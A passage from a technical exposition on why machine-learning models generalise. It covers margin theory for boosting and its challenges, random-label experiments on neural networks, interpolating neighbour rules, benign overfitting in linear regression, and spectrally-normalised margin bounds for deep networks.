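
which lies between $-1$ and $1$ and is close to 1 when nearly all the votes are for the right label. At round 5, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5. By round 100 none did. The algorithm keeps working on narrowly won examples after it has got every one of them right, because step 4 leaves the most importance on those with the smallest margins.

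Schapire and colleagues also proved that boosting leaves few training examples with small margins if the base classifiers are accurate enough. For instance, if every base classifier has a weighted error of at most 40%, then after 500 rounds at most 0.6% of the training examples have margins of 0.05 or less.

They then connected margins to test error. With high probability, every weighted vote satisfies, for all $\theta>0$ at once,

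$$\text{test error}\leq\big(\text{share of training examples with margin}\leq\theta\big)+\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\theta^2}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, and $d$ is the VC dimension of the base classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound because a vote with wide margins is close to a much smaller vote. Suppose we draw $N$ base classifiers at random, each with probability proportional to its weight in the vote, and give them equal votes. On an example with margin $\theta$, the chance that the sample's margin drops to $\theta/2$ or below is at most $e^{-N\theta^2/8}$. For $\theta=0.5$ and $N=200$ that is about 0.2%, whether the full vote has a thousand trees or a million. There are few enough small votes for their training error to be a reliable guide to their test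 error, and this guarantee extends to the large vote.

The bound is very loose. With a million possible base classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\theta=0.5$, the added term alone comes to about a third. Schapire and colleagues offered it as an explanation of the shape of the error curves and said it could not give practical numerical predictions.

They also gave an example in which voting fails because the combined classifier is effectively a look-up table. Each base classifier gives one label at a single point and the other label everywhere else, except for two that give the same label everywhere, one for each label. For any training set of $n$ examples, a vote of $2n$ of these classifiers labels every example correctly. Away from the training points the votes cancel exactly and give no basis for a prediction. The margins on the training examples are all only $1/n$, so the margin bound correctly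 gives no assurance about new data.

The support vector machine divides its margin by the Euclidean length of $w$. Boosting instead divides by the sum of the votes, which suits coordinates that all have the same range, such as the $\pm1$ outputs of trees. In its separable form, the support vector machine maximises the smallest margin, whereas AdaBoost minimises a sum over all examples in which small margins count exponentially more.

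### A larger minimum margin and a higher test error

If wide margins cause low test error, an algorithm that maximises them directly should beat AdaBoost. In 1999 the statistician Leo Breiman built one, arc-gv. It follows the same steps as AdaBoost but reduces the weight of each vote by $\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}$, where $\rho_t$ is the smallest training margin so far. Under suitable conditions, the smallest margin approaches its largest possible value. In Breiman's experiments, which used trees of a fixed size as base classifiers, arc-gv produced consistently higher margins than AdaBoost but worse test error in almost every case. He concluded that the margin explanation was in serious doubt.

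In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and trees of 16 leaves, averaging over ten random splits of each dataset, and got the same result as Breiman. This table lists the figure for AdaBoost first, then the one for arc-gv.

| Dataset | Test error | Minimum margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
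| Ionosphere | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Their defence of the margin account rests on the last column. The bound depends on the complexity $d$ of the base classifiers as well as on the margins, and arc-gv's trees are deeper, though they have the same number of leaves. Deep trees apply longer sequences of tests and come in many more shapes. The individual trees also overfitted more, with a larger difference between test and training errors for arc-gv on all five datasets. So the margin was not the only thing that varied in Breiman's comparison.

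Tree depth explains some rows better than others. On the digits 1 and 7, the trees are almost the same depth, 7.47 against 7.41, and the difference between test and training error is 2.0 points against 1.9. Tree depth can hardly explain why arc-gv's test error there is nearly twice AdaBoost's, on test sets of 5,000 images.

Reyzin and Schapire then removed the problem of tree depth by using decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. AdaBoost still had slightly lower test error on four of the five datasets, but arc-gv no longer had the better margins overall. Its minimum margin was usually larger, but its average margin was between 0.05 and 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. The bound depends on the share of examples with margins below a threshold, so a slightly larger minimum does not make up for much lower margins elsewhere. Reyzin and Schapire left open whether any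 base classifier of fixed complexity would let arc-gv raise the whole margin distribution, which would have been the cleaner test.

Later theory also moved away from the single worst example. In 2011, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than one Breiman had derived from the minimum margin. Their bound combines a margin threshold, which they call the Emargin, with the training error at that threshold. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had both a larger Emargin and a smaller test error than LP-AdaBoost, which is designed to maximise the minimum margin. Gao and Zhou refined the bounds again in 2013 by using more information about the margin distribution. These results answer Breiman's objection to the margin account, but they also make the account harder to refute, because its defenders can now appeal to several features of the distribution. Improving the margin distribution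 of a finished ensemble, with its complexity fixed, can also fail to reduce test error.

In *Margin Maximization as Lossless Maximal Compression*, Nikolaou, Reeve and Brown (2020) tried to explain margin maximisation in terms of information. They prove that, on training data without contradictory labels, it amounts to keeping everything in the input that helps to predict the label and discarding the rest. In their experiments with gradient boosting, a relative of AdaBoost, average test error was lowest once the model had reached that state. But the state can't be sufficient for generalisation, because it is defined only on the training set. The look-up vote described above also reaches it, because its output on each training example is either $1/n$ or $-1/n$, which encodes only the label.

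### Fitting noise locally and averaging

In *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015, journal version 2017), Wyner, Olson and colleagues proposed a different cause for AdaBoost's success. They started from the random forest, which does about as well as AdaBoost but has no comparable explanation based on margins. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the training set, considers a random subset of the input's features at each split, and usually keeps splitting until the tree fits its sample perfectly. The trees then vote with equal weight. The procedure does not reweight hard examples or optimise the combined vote.

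Wyner and colleagues argue that the forest does well because it interpolates, although statisticians had long taught that fitting every label must ruin a classifier. A fully grown tree fits a mislabelled example by confining it to a small region, so the wrong label does little damage elsewhere. These regions differ from tree to tree, and the wrong label wins the vote only where more than half of them overlap, which is often a smaller area than a typical region. Wyner and colleagues call the result a "spiked-smooth" classifier, which follows the general trend of the data but has narrow spikes at the noisy points.

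They argue that AdaBoost works the same way. A long run of boosting can be split into a weighted sum of classifiers that each fit the training data perfectly, so later rounds average over interpolating classifiers much as a random forest does. In their simulations, AdaBoost's error on test points near mislabelled examples kept falling with more rounds. This would also explain the result on the letters data, where test error fell long after training error had reached zero. They offer the shared mechanism as a conjecture and, based on it, recommend boosting large trees for many rounds without early stopping.

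This explanation belongs with the memory account. When each leaf of a tree holds a single training example, the tree returns a stored label for each query, and the forest weights each stored example by how many trees place the query in its leaf. The forest is therefore a nearest-neighbour vote in which the trees determine which examples count as near. Unlike the margin bounds that Steinwart criticised, this explanation was designed for noisy data.

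Local fitting cannot be the whole cause, because the look-up vote fits its training examples as locally as possible and learns nothing. What the averaged pieces predict between the examples also matters a great deal. Boosting does not need to interpolate either. Reyzin and Schapire's stumps misclassified some training examples, shown by negative margins, on three of the five datasets, but still reached test errors of 4 to 7% there. Averaging itself does not explain those results either. On an artificial dataset called ringnorm, Schapire and colleagues found that boosting stumps cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2% while slightly increasing the variation between training runs, which averaging is supposed to reduce. Wyner and colleagues' proposal is therefore most convincing for the large trees they recommend.

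### How little structure a margin needs

Support vector machines and boosting both find linear boundaries in some space of coordinates. Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Margin in Abstract Spaces*, asked whether margins help in a space that has no linear structure, only a distance between objects. This question arises in practice with strings. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) points out that edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one string into another, does not fit into the spaces that kernels use without large distortion.

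Their simplest classifier has a centre $c$ and two radii. Inputs within distance $r$ of the centre are positive, those farther than $R$ are negative, and no data fall in between. If $R>3r$, such classifiers are learnable in every space, because no two points $x$ and $x'$ can receive all four combinations of labels. If some centre makes both points positive, each is within $r$ of it, so they are at most $2r$ apart. If another centre makes $x$ positive and $x'$ negative, they are more than $R-r$ apart, which exceeds $2r$. Both cannot be true, so the VC dimension is at most 1, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy has an upper bound that is the same for all spaces. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

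When $R<3r$ the guarantee can fail completely. One counterexample starts with an infinite list of points and adds, for every finite group of them, a centre at distance $r$ from the members and slightly more than $R$ from every other point on the list. These distances are consistent as long as $R<3r$, and the centres can produce any labelling of any finite set, so no amount of data is enough. Ashlagi and colleagues find the same kind of threshold for weighted sums of distances to reference points. If the weights total at most 1 in absolute value and no two inputs are more than 1 apart, margins above 1/3 suffice in every space, but smaller margins fail in some.

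A threshold of 1/3 is far above the margins in most linear problems, so the triangle inequality alone does not explain why those problems are learnable. Learnability also depends on the space containing the examples, as the nearest-neighbour rule helps to show. Suppose every positive example is at least $2\gamma$ from every negative one, and define a function as half the distance to the nearest negative minus half the distance to the nearest positive. This function separates the examples with margin $\gamma$, and its sign gives the one-nearest-neighbour prediction. Its values at any two points also differ by at most the distance between them. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the class of all functions with this last property is learnable at every margin exactly when, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius cover the space.

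An infinite-dimensional ball fails this condition, yet linear classifiers with a margin are learnable there. Requiring distance between the classes is much weaker than requiring distance from a flat boundary. For example, $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all about 1.41 apart, so a gap in distance permits every labelling of them, however large $n$ is. The linear margin for any such labelling is at most $1/\sqrt n$, so a linear margin of 0.1 permits arbitrary labels on at most 100 of them.

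Ashlagi and colleagues also show that not every problem learnable with margins can be recast as a linear one. Their counterexample is the class of all functions on the whole numbers whose absolute value at $n$ is at most $1/\log n$. These functions can reach a margin of $\gamma$ only where $1/\log n$ is at least $\gamma$, which leaves about $e^{1/\gamma}$ inputs. In any linear space where margin learning works, the number of points that can take arbitrary labels grows no faster than some fixed power of $1/\gamma$, and $e^{1/\gamma}$ outgrows every such power. At a margin of 0.1, the class can label about 22,000 inputs arbitrarily, compared with 100 for a linear classifier in Euclidean space. Its functions can take any sign at each input, so the label of one number gives no information about the label of another. The margin makes the problem learnable by limiting the possible inputs to a finite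 list, and the learner has to memorise a label for each.

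## Models that fit their training data perfectly, from 2016

On the classical view, if a model can fit any set of labels, fitting the training data perfectly is no evidence that it will predict well, since it would have fitted wrong labels just as well. Experiments in 2016 showed that ordinary image classifiers can fit any labels in this way, although they also label new images well. Theorists then had to explain how a model can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still predict accurately.

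### Networks trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on images with their true labels, then on the same images with every label replaced by a random one, without retuning the training settings. The images came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other networks in the table are fully connected, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units each. The table gives results without regularisation, the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting.

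| Network | Dataset | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 82.00% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% |

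Networks trained on random labels had test accuracy at chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels.

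The networks are large enough for this. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each example a ReLU unit that switches on just before it. Setting the units' weights in order along the line fits each example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, this takes roughly 100,000 weights, and the networks in the experiment had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

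The experiment rules out a whole class of explanations. Suppose a theory limits the generalisation gap using only the architecture, the training method, the inputs and the number of examples. These are the same for true and random labels, so on CIFAR-10 the limit must be at least 90 points, the gap on random labels. It cannot explain why small Inception has a gap of only 14 points on true labels. Zhang and colleagues name three standard quantities that fail in this way:

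- The VC dimension of these networks exceeds the number of training examples.
- The Rademacher complexity is $\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\sup_h \frac1n\sum_i \sigma_i h(x_i)\big]$, where the $\sigma_i$ are random signs and $h$ ranges over the functions in the class. It measures how well the best function matches random labels. If the match is perfect it equals 1, and the resulting bound on the error is trivial.
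- Uniform stability limits how much the model's loss can change when one training example changes. It covers every possible labelling at once, so it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones.

Regularisation doesn't account for the difference either. Test accuracy on ImageNet was 77.84% with data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) and two other regularisers, and 59.80% with none of them, both far above chance. With the two other regularisers, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels. In one exception, on CIFAR-10, AlexNet failed to fit random labels when training penalised large weights.

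The random-label experiments do not rule out explanations that depend on the labels, such as the normalised margin. A network might fit true labels with a wide margin and random labels with a narrow one, as linear classifiers tend to, though Zhang and colleagues remarked that margin theory had no direct counterpart for neural networks at the time. The experiments do not rule out the memory account either. The one-nearest-neighbour rule would also fit random labels perfectly and do no better than chance on new images, yet it works on real data when similar inputs share a label. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that networks combine "massive memorization" with learning in the traditional sense.

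### Shared patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replied that networks fit real data differently from noise. They trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. On noise images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. Real examples therefore seem to share patterns that a network picks up early.

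They also replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, considerably slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

Arpit and colleagues also estimated how close the networks' boundaries ran to the data. For each held-out CIFAR-10 image, they searched for a version that differed too little for a person to notice but that the network classified differently. They found such images much more often for networks trained on noise, so the boundaries of those networks ran closer to the data. This is what we would expect from the margin account, but it doesn't show that networks trained on real images predict better because their boundaries are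 farther from the data.

The results are evidence against brute-force storage, in which an example's content doesn't matter. They are weaker evidence against the memory account, even though Arpit and colleagues cite the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule as the standard example of memorising. A neighbour rule that has stored only part of a dataset can label typical images correctly and will tend to get unusual ones wrong. Some examples would also be consistently easier for it to label than others.

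### Neighbour rules that fit noise and still work

Fitting the noise reduced accuracy in those experiments, but it doesn't have to. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed a neighbour rule that fits every label and still approaches the lowest achievable error, $R^*$. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and labels 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Find the $k+1$ stored examples closest to the query, and let $r$ be the distance to the farthest of them.
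2. Give each of the other $k$ examples the weight $(\text{distance}/r)^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and $d/2$.
3. Take the weighted average of their $k$ labels.
4. Predict class 1 if the average is above one half, and class 0 otherwise.

The weight grows without limit as the query approaches a stored example, so the rule returns the stored label at the example itself. A short distance away, the other neighbours outweigh it. For example, suppose that $d = 3$, $\delta = 1$ and $k = 10$, and that one neighbour has the wrong label and the other nine are at distance $0.8r$. Their total weight is $9/0.8 = 11.25$, so the wrong label prevails only within $r/11.25$, or about $0.09r$, of its example. That region has 0.07% of the volume of a ball of radius $r$. The one-neighbour rule would return the wrong label wherever that example is the closest, which is roughly a tenth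 of the same ball.

Let $\eta(x)$ again be the probability of class 1 at input $x$, and $\hat\eta(x)$ the rule's weighted average. If the inputs are spread evenly over a region and $\eta$ changes by at most $A\cdot\text{distance}^\alpha$ between two points, Belkin and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta-\eta)^2\big] \leq A^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^{2\alpha}\big] + \sigma^2\left(k e^{-k/4} + \frac{d}{c_0(d-2\delta)\,k}\right),$$

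where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the label noise and $c_0$ depends on the region's shape. The term with $r$ is the cost of using examples at a distance, and the rest is the cost of noise. The factor $d/(d-2\delta)$ is the average squared weight in a ball around the query, which is infinite once $\delta$ reaches $d/2$. Below that limit, the noise averages out as $k$ grows, much as it does in an ordinary vote.

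With the best choice of $k$, the squared error falls like $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. This is the best rate any method can guarantee under these smoothness assumptions, so fitting the noise multiplies the error by at most a constant. The error still falls slowly in high dimensions. For $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 20$, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

Another of their rules divides the space into simplices (triangles in the plane) with training examples at the corners, and interpolates the labels linearly inside each. If one corner has the wrong label, the rule predicts that label in $1/2^d$ of the simplex in $d$ dimensions, while the one-neighbour rule gets about $1/d$ of it wrong. In 20 dimensions, these shares are about one in a million for the simplex rule and 5% for the one-neighbour rule, so extra dimensions make the noise less harmful to the simplex rule.

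Both rules have the "spiked-smooth" shape that Wyner and colleagues had proposed for random forests and boosting. They also show that a classifier can succeed even when its boundary is close to the data. A small region of wrong answers surrounds each mislabelled training example. Belkin and colleagues prove that if every input has some chance of a wrong label, and an interpolating classifier approaches $R^*$, then with enough data every point is likely to lie arbitrarily close to such a region. Random test inputs rarely land in these regions because their total volume is negligible. The regions may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed by a tiny amount so that a network misclassifies them.

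### Benign overfitting in linear regression

Linear models can also absorb noise, but in unused directions instead of small regions. In linear regression the label is a number, $y = \theta^*\cdot x + \text{noise}$. With more coordinates than examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The usual choice is the shortest, called the minimum-norm or smallest-weight interpolator. Gradient descent on the squared error finds it when started from zero, because each step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the weights.

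Such a model can fit noise harmlessly. For example, suppose there are $n = 100$ training examples, and each input has one strong coordinate $s$ with variance 1 and $p = 10^6$ weak coordinates with variance $\varepsilon$ each. The label is $s$ plus noise. The weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, because their dot product is typically a thousand times smaller than the squared length of either. The interpolator can therefore fit each example's noise along a direction that the other examples barely share. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all these directions, so the fitted noise hardly affects its prediction. The resulting squared error is about $n/p$, or 0.01%, of the noise variance.

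This works only if the weak coordinates do not also absorb the signal. The interpolator's weight on $s$ is about $n/(n+\varepsilon p)$ of the correct value. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, that fraction is 100/101, and the total excess error is about 1% of the noise variance when signal and noise are similar in size. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the weight shrinks to 100/1,100, or 9% of the correct value. The noise is still harmless, but the predictions are almost as bad as always answering zero.

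Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general condition. Let $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and define two effective counts of the directions after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

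Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. As long as $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, the expected squared error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

In the example where $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $k^*$ is 1 and $R_1$ is a million, so the formula gives $1/n + n/p$. Preserving the signal also requires the total variance, relative to $\lambda_1$, to be small compared with $n$. Benign overfitting therefore requires many more weak directions than examples, but little total variance.

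These requirements are in tension. With infinitely many dimensions and $\lambda_k = k^{-a}(\ln(k+1))^{-b}$, overfitting is benign only when $a = 1$ and $b > 1$. A large but finite number of dimensions allows a much wider range of variances. Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not cover deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes that the inputs have independent components after a rotation. The choice of norm can also matter. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can lead to very different outcomes.

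### When every training example is a support vector

In high enough dimensions, the smallest-weight interpolator of labels $\pm1$ is also the maximum-margin classifier. This is easiest to prove when the training inputs are perpendicular to one another and the boundary passes through the origin. The maximum-margin classifier minimises $\|w\|^2$ subject to $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\geq1$. Any part of $w$ perpendicular to all the inputs adds length without changing a training score, so the solution has the form $w=\sum_i\beta_ix_i$. Then $w\cdot x_i=\beta_i\|x_i\|^2$, and

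$$\|w\|^2=\sum_i\frac{(w\cdot x_i)^2}{\|x_i\|^2}.$$

Each training score has its own term in this sum, so the minimum makes each one as small as its constraint allows. That means $y_i(w\cdot x_i)=1$ for every example, or equivalently $w\cdot x_i=y_i$. Every example is a support vector, and $w$ fits the labels exactly with the smallest possible weights:

$$w=\sum_i\frac{y_i}{\|x_i\|^2}\,x_i .$$

The score of a new input is therefore a vote of all the stored examples, weighted by their similarity to it. The same formula describes both a memory of the whole training set and the boundary with the widest margin.

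Real inputs are not exactly perpendicular. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that the coincidence is still very likely when there are enough dimensions. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, then found the exact condition. Let $K$ be the matrix of dot products between training inputs, which must be invertible. Every example is a support vector if and only if

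$$y_i\,(K^{-1}y)_i>0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The numbers $(K^{-1}y)_i$ are the coefficients of the examples in the smallest-weight interpolator. The support vector machine's dual problem is the same as the interpolator's, except that no coefficient may have the opposite sign to its label. If the interpolator's coefficients already meet this requirement, the two solutions are the same.

Hsu and colleagues also give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. They leave out each example in turn and compute the smallest-weight interpolator of the others. Every example is a support vector exactly when no left-out example gets a score of 1 or more in the direction of its label. An example is not a support vector if fitting the others already gives it a higher score than it needs.

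For random inputs with independent coordinates, the condition is very likely to hold when Bartlett and colleagues' effective counts for all directions, $R_0$ and $r_0$, are much larger than $n$ and $n\log n$ respectively. Muthukumar and colleagues' earlier result for unequal variances required $R_0$ far above $n^2\log n$ and $r_0$ far above $n^{3/2}\log n$. If all the variances are equal, both counts equal the number of dimensions. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that for Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates and equal variances, the change to every example being a support vector is sharp and occurs near $2n\log n$ dimensions. For 10,000 examples that is about 184,000 dimensions. By Cover's count, random labels usually become separable at only 5,000, so between these two figures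 the classes are usually separable but some examples are not support vectors. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that the coincidence requires far more dimensions when the norm is the sum of absolute weights, as it is in boosting.

Because of this coincidence, researchers can study the maximum-margin classifier with the tools of linear regression. Muthukumar and colleagues used it to show that the same weights can fail at regression but succeed at classification. The example with a million weak coordinates behaves this way when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. If the label is now the sign of $s$, without noise, each of the 100 training examples has a coefficient of about $0.001$ in size, and together they give $s$ a weight of about 0.07. For a new input, the stored private directions contribute a random amount of about 0.01. The score is far too small to be an accurate estimate of $s$, but its sign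 is wrong for only about 4% of inputs, all with $s$ close to zero.

Every training example here is a support vector, because a left-out example would typically get a score of about 0.07 and almost certainly not 1. The bound based on the number of support vectors is therefore 100%. The bound based on the margin is about 95%, although the true error is 4%. Hsu and colleagues show that whenever their conditions hold, the standard margin bound is very likely to be at least one half. Bounds that use the whole margin distribution do not help either, because all the training examples have exactly the same margin. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that margin bounds are a misleading explanation for the success of such models.

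This case also shows that a classifier can store a training example without depending on it. All 100 examples have non-zero weight, but for about 96 of them, the classifier would still predict the correct label if that example were left out of training, so it memorises only about four labels in Feldman's sense. The strong coordinate that the examples share lets it classify new inputs, while the private directions do little except make the fit exact.

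The norm of the weights can also mislead when researchers compare models that use different representations of the same data. Zhang and colleagues computed a smallest-norm interpolator for the MNIST digits and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets reduced the error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. They concluded that the norm does not predict generalisation. However, the comparison does not test the normalised margin, because preprocessing also changes the lengths of the inputs.

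### Distance from the data and growth in norm

Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, derive bounds on new errors without assuming that the data are random. Let $w$ be the smallest-weight interpolator of the training set, and let $w'$ be the one that also fits a new example $(x,y)$. For linear models, their argument goes as follows. Both vectors give the same scores on the training inputs, so $w'-w$ is perpendicular to all of those inputs. Since $w'$ gives the new example its correct label, the error of $w$ is

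$$y-w\cdot x=(w'-w)\cdot x .$$

Only the part of $x$ that is not a combination of training inputs contributes to this product. If that part has length $D$, the error is at most $D\,\|w'-w\|$ in size. The vector $w$ is a combination of training inputs and so is perpendicular to $w'-w$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|w'-w\|^2=\|w'\|^2-\|w\|^2$, which gives

$$(y-w\cdot x)^2\leq D^2\left(\|w'\|^2-\|w\|^2\right).$$

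The squared error is thus at most the squared distance of the new input from the training data, multiplied by the increase in squared norm needed to fit it. For several new examples, the bound applies to their average squared error, where $D^2$ is the largest average squared score that a weight vector of length 1 can give them while giving every training input a score of zero.

$D$ is zero when a new input is a linear combination of the training inputs, even if it is far from all of them, so $D$ differs from the distance that a nearest-neighbour rule uses. For example, if the training set contains the input $(1,0)$, the new input $(10,0)$ is 9 away from it, but $D$ is zero because $(10,0)$ is a multiple of $(1,0)$. If a linear rule fits both examples, the interpolator predicts the new label exactly.

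For one new example the two sides of the bound are equal, so it limits the error only if something limits the growth in norm. Raginsky and Recht get such a limit by assuming that one weight vector $w^*$ fits every possible example. As examples arrive one at a time, the total growth in squared norm is then at most $\|w^*\|^2$. If the examples are independent draws from the same source and no input is longer than $R$, the expected squared error, averaged over training sets of up to $n$ examples, is at most $R^2\|w^*\|^2/n$. This resembles the perceptron argument, with growth in norm in place of mistakes. It does not cover random label noise, which no fixed $w^*$ can fit. That case needs Bartlett and colleagues' more detailed analysis.

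Their result for support vector machines is about leaving out one training example at a time. Let $w$ be the maximum-margin solution on all $n$ examples, with its smallest training score set at 1, and let $w_{-i}$ be the solution without example $i$. For any training set that a boundary through the origin separates,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w_{-i}\cdot x_i)\big)\leq\frac{R^2\|w\|^2}{n}.$$

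Each term on the left is how far a left-out example falls short of a score of 1, and it is at most $R^2$ times the example's weight in the full solution. Those weights again add up to $\|w\|^2=1/\gamma^2$, so the right side is the earlier ratio $R^2/\gamma^2$ divided by $n$. A wrong answer falls short by at least 1, so the right side also bounds the share of left-out examples that the machine gets wrong. Raginsky and Recht credit the result to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book, where the data were random from the start. Raginsky and Recht use randomness only at the end, to turn errors on left-out examples into expected errors on new ones.

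The inequality also shows why the margin bound fails for the classifier with a million weak coordinates. The right side is about 0.95 and the left side, the average shortfall from the required score, is about 0.94, so the bound on the shortfall is almost exact. Left-out examples score only about 0.06 on average in the right direction, but 96% of them are still classified correctly.

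## Margin theory for deep networks, from 2017

The random-label experiments left open whether networks fit true labels with wider normalised margins than they fit random labels. To explain generalisation by such a difference, theorists needed a suitable way to normalise margins in a deep network and a reason why ordinary training, which only reduces the training loss, should produce wide margins.

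### Normalising by spectral norms

Increasing every weight by 10% in a five-layer ReLU network with no constant terms raises every positive margin by 61% without changing any prediction. Training inflates margins in this way because larger scores reduce the loss. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with random ones. The two trained networks had similar distributions of raw margins, although only the one trained on true labels could classify new images. When Bartlett and colleagues divided the margins by a measure of the size of the weights, the network trained on random labels had clearly smaller margins.

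That measure depends mainly on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, $\|A\|_\sigma$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU units never move two vectors farther apart, so if an input moves by a distance $r$, the vector of scores moves by at most $r$ times the product of the layers' spectral norms. Suppose this product is 50 and an image has a margin of 10. Moving the image by one unit changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2 \times 50$, or about 71, so the image is at least $10/71$, or about 0.14, from the boundary. The true distance can be much larger, because a signal rarely lies in the direction that every layer stretches most.

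For a ReLU network with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every $\gamma>0$ at once,

$$\text{test error}\leq\big(\text{share of training examples with margin}\leq\gamma\big)+\tilde O\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R\,\ln W}{\gamma\,n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R=s_1s_2\cdots s_L\,\Big(\sum_{j}(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

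Here $s_j$ is the spectral norm of layer $j$'s matrix, and $a_j$ is the distance of that matrix from a reference matrix chosen in advance.

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\gamma$ is a raw margin. Raising it puts more training examples below the threshold but shrinks the term that contains $R$.
- $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. If every input has length $B$, it equals $B\sqrt n$, so the term with $R$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$.
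- The product of spectral norms, divided by $\gamma$, is the inverse of a normalised margin.
- The other factor of $R$ measures how far the weights are from the reference matrices. To compute $a_j$, subtract the reference matrix from layer $j$'s matrix, take the length of each unit's vector of incoming weights in the result, and add up these lengths. Zero is a suitable reference for AlexNet. The identity matrix suits residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a copy of its input.
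- $W$ is the width of the widest layer, or the input dimension if that is larger. It appears explicitly only inside a logarithm.

The proof counts the networks that can be told apart by their outputs on the training inputs, ignoring differences that are small compared with the margin. It replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest one from a finite list. Later layers can multiply the resulting error by up to the product of their spectral norms, so networks with larger norms need lists with more closely spaced matrices. A larger margin allows more error, so the lists can be shorter. With fewer possible networks, training error is a more reliable guide to test error.

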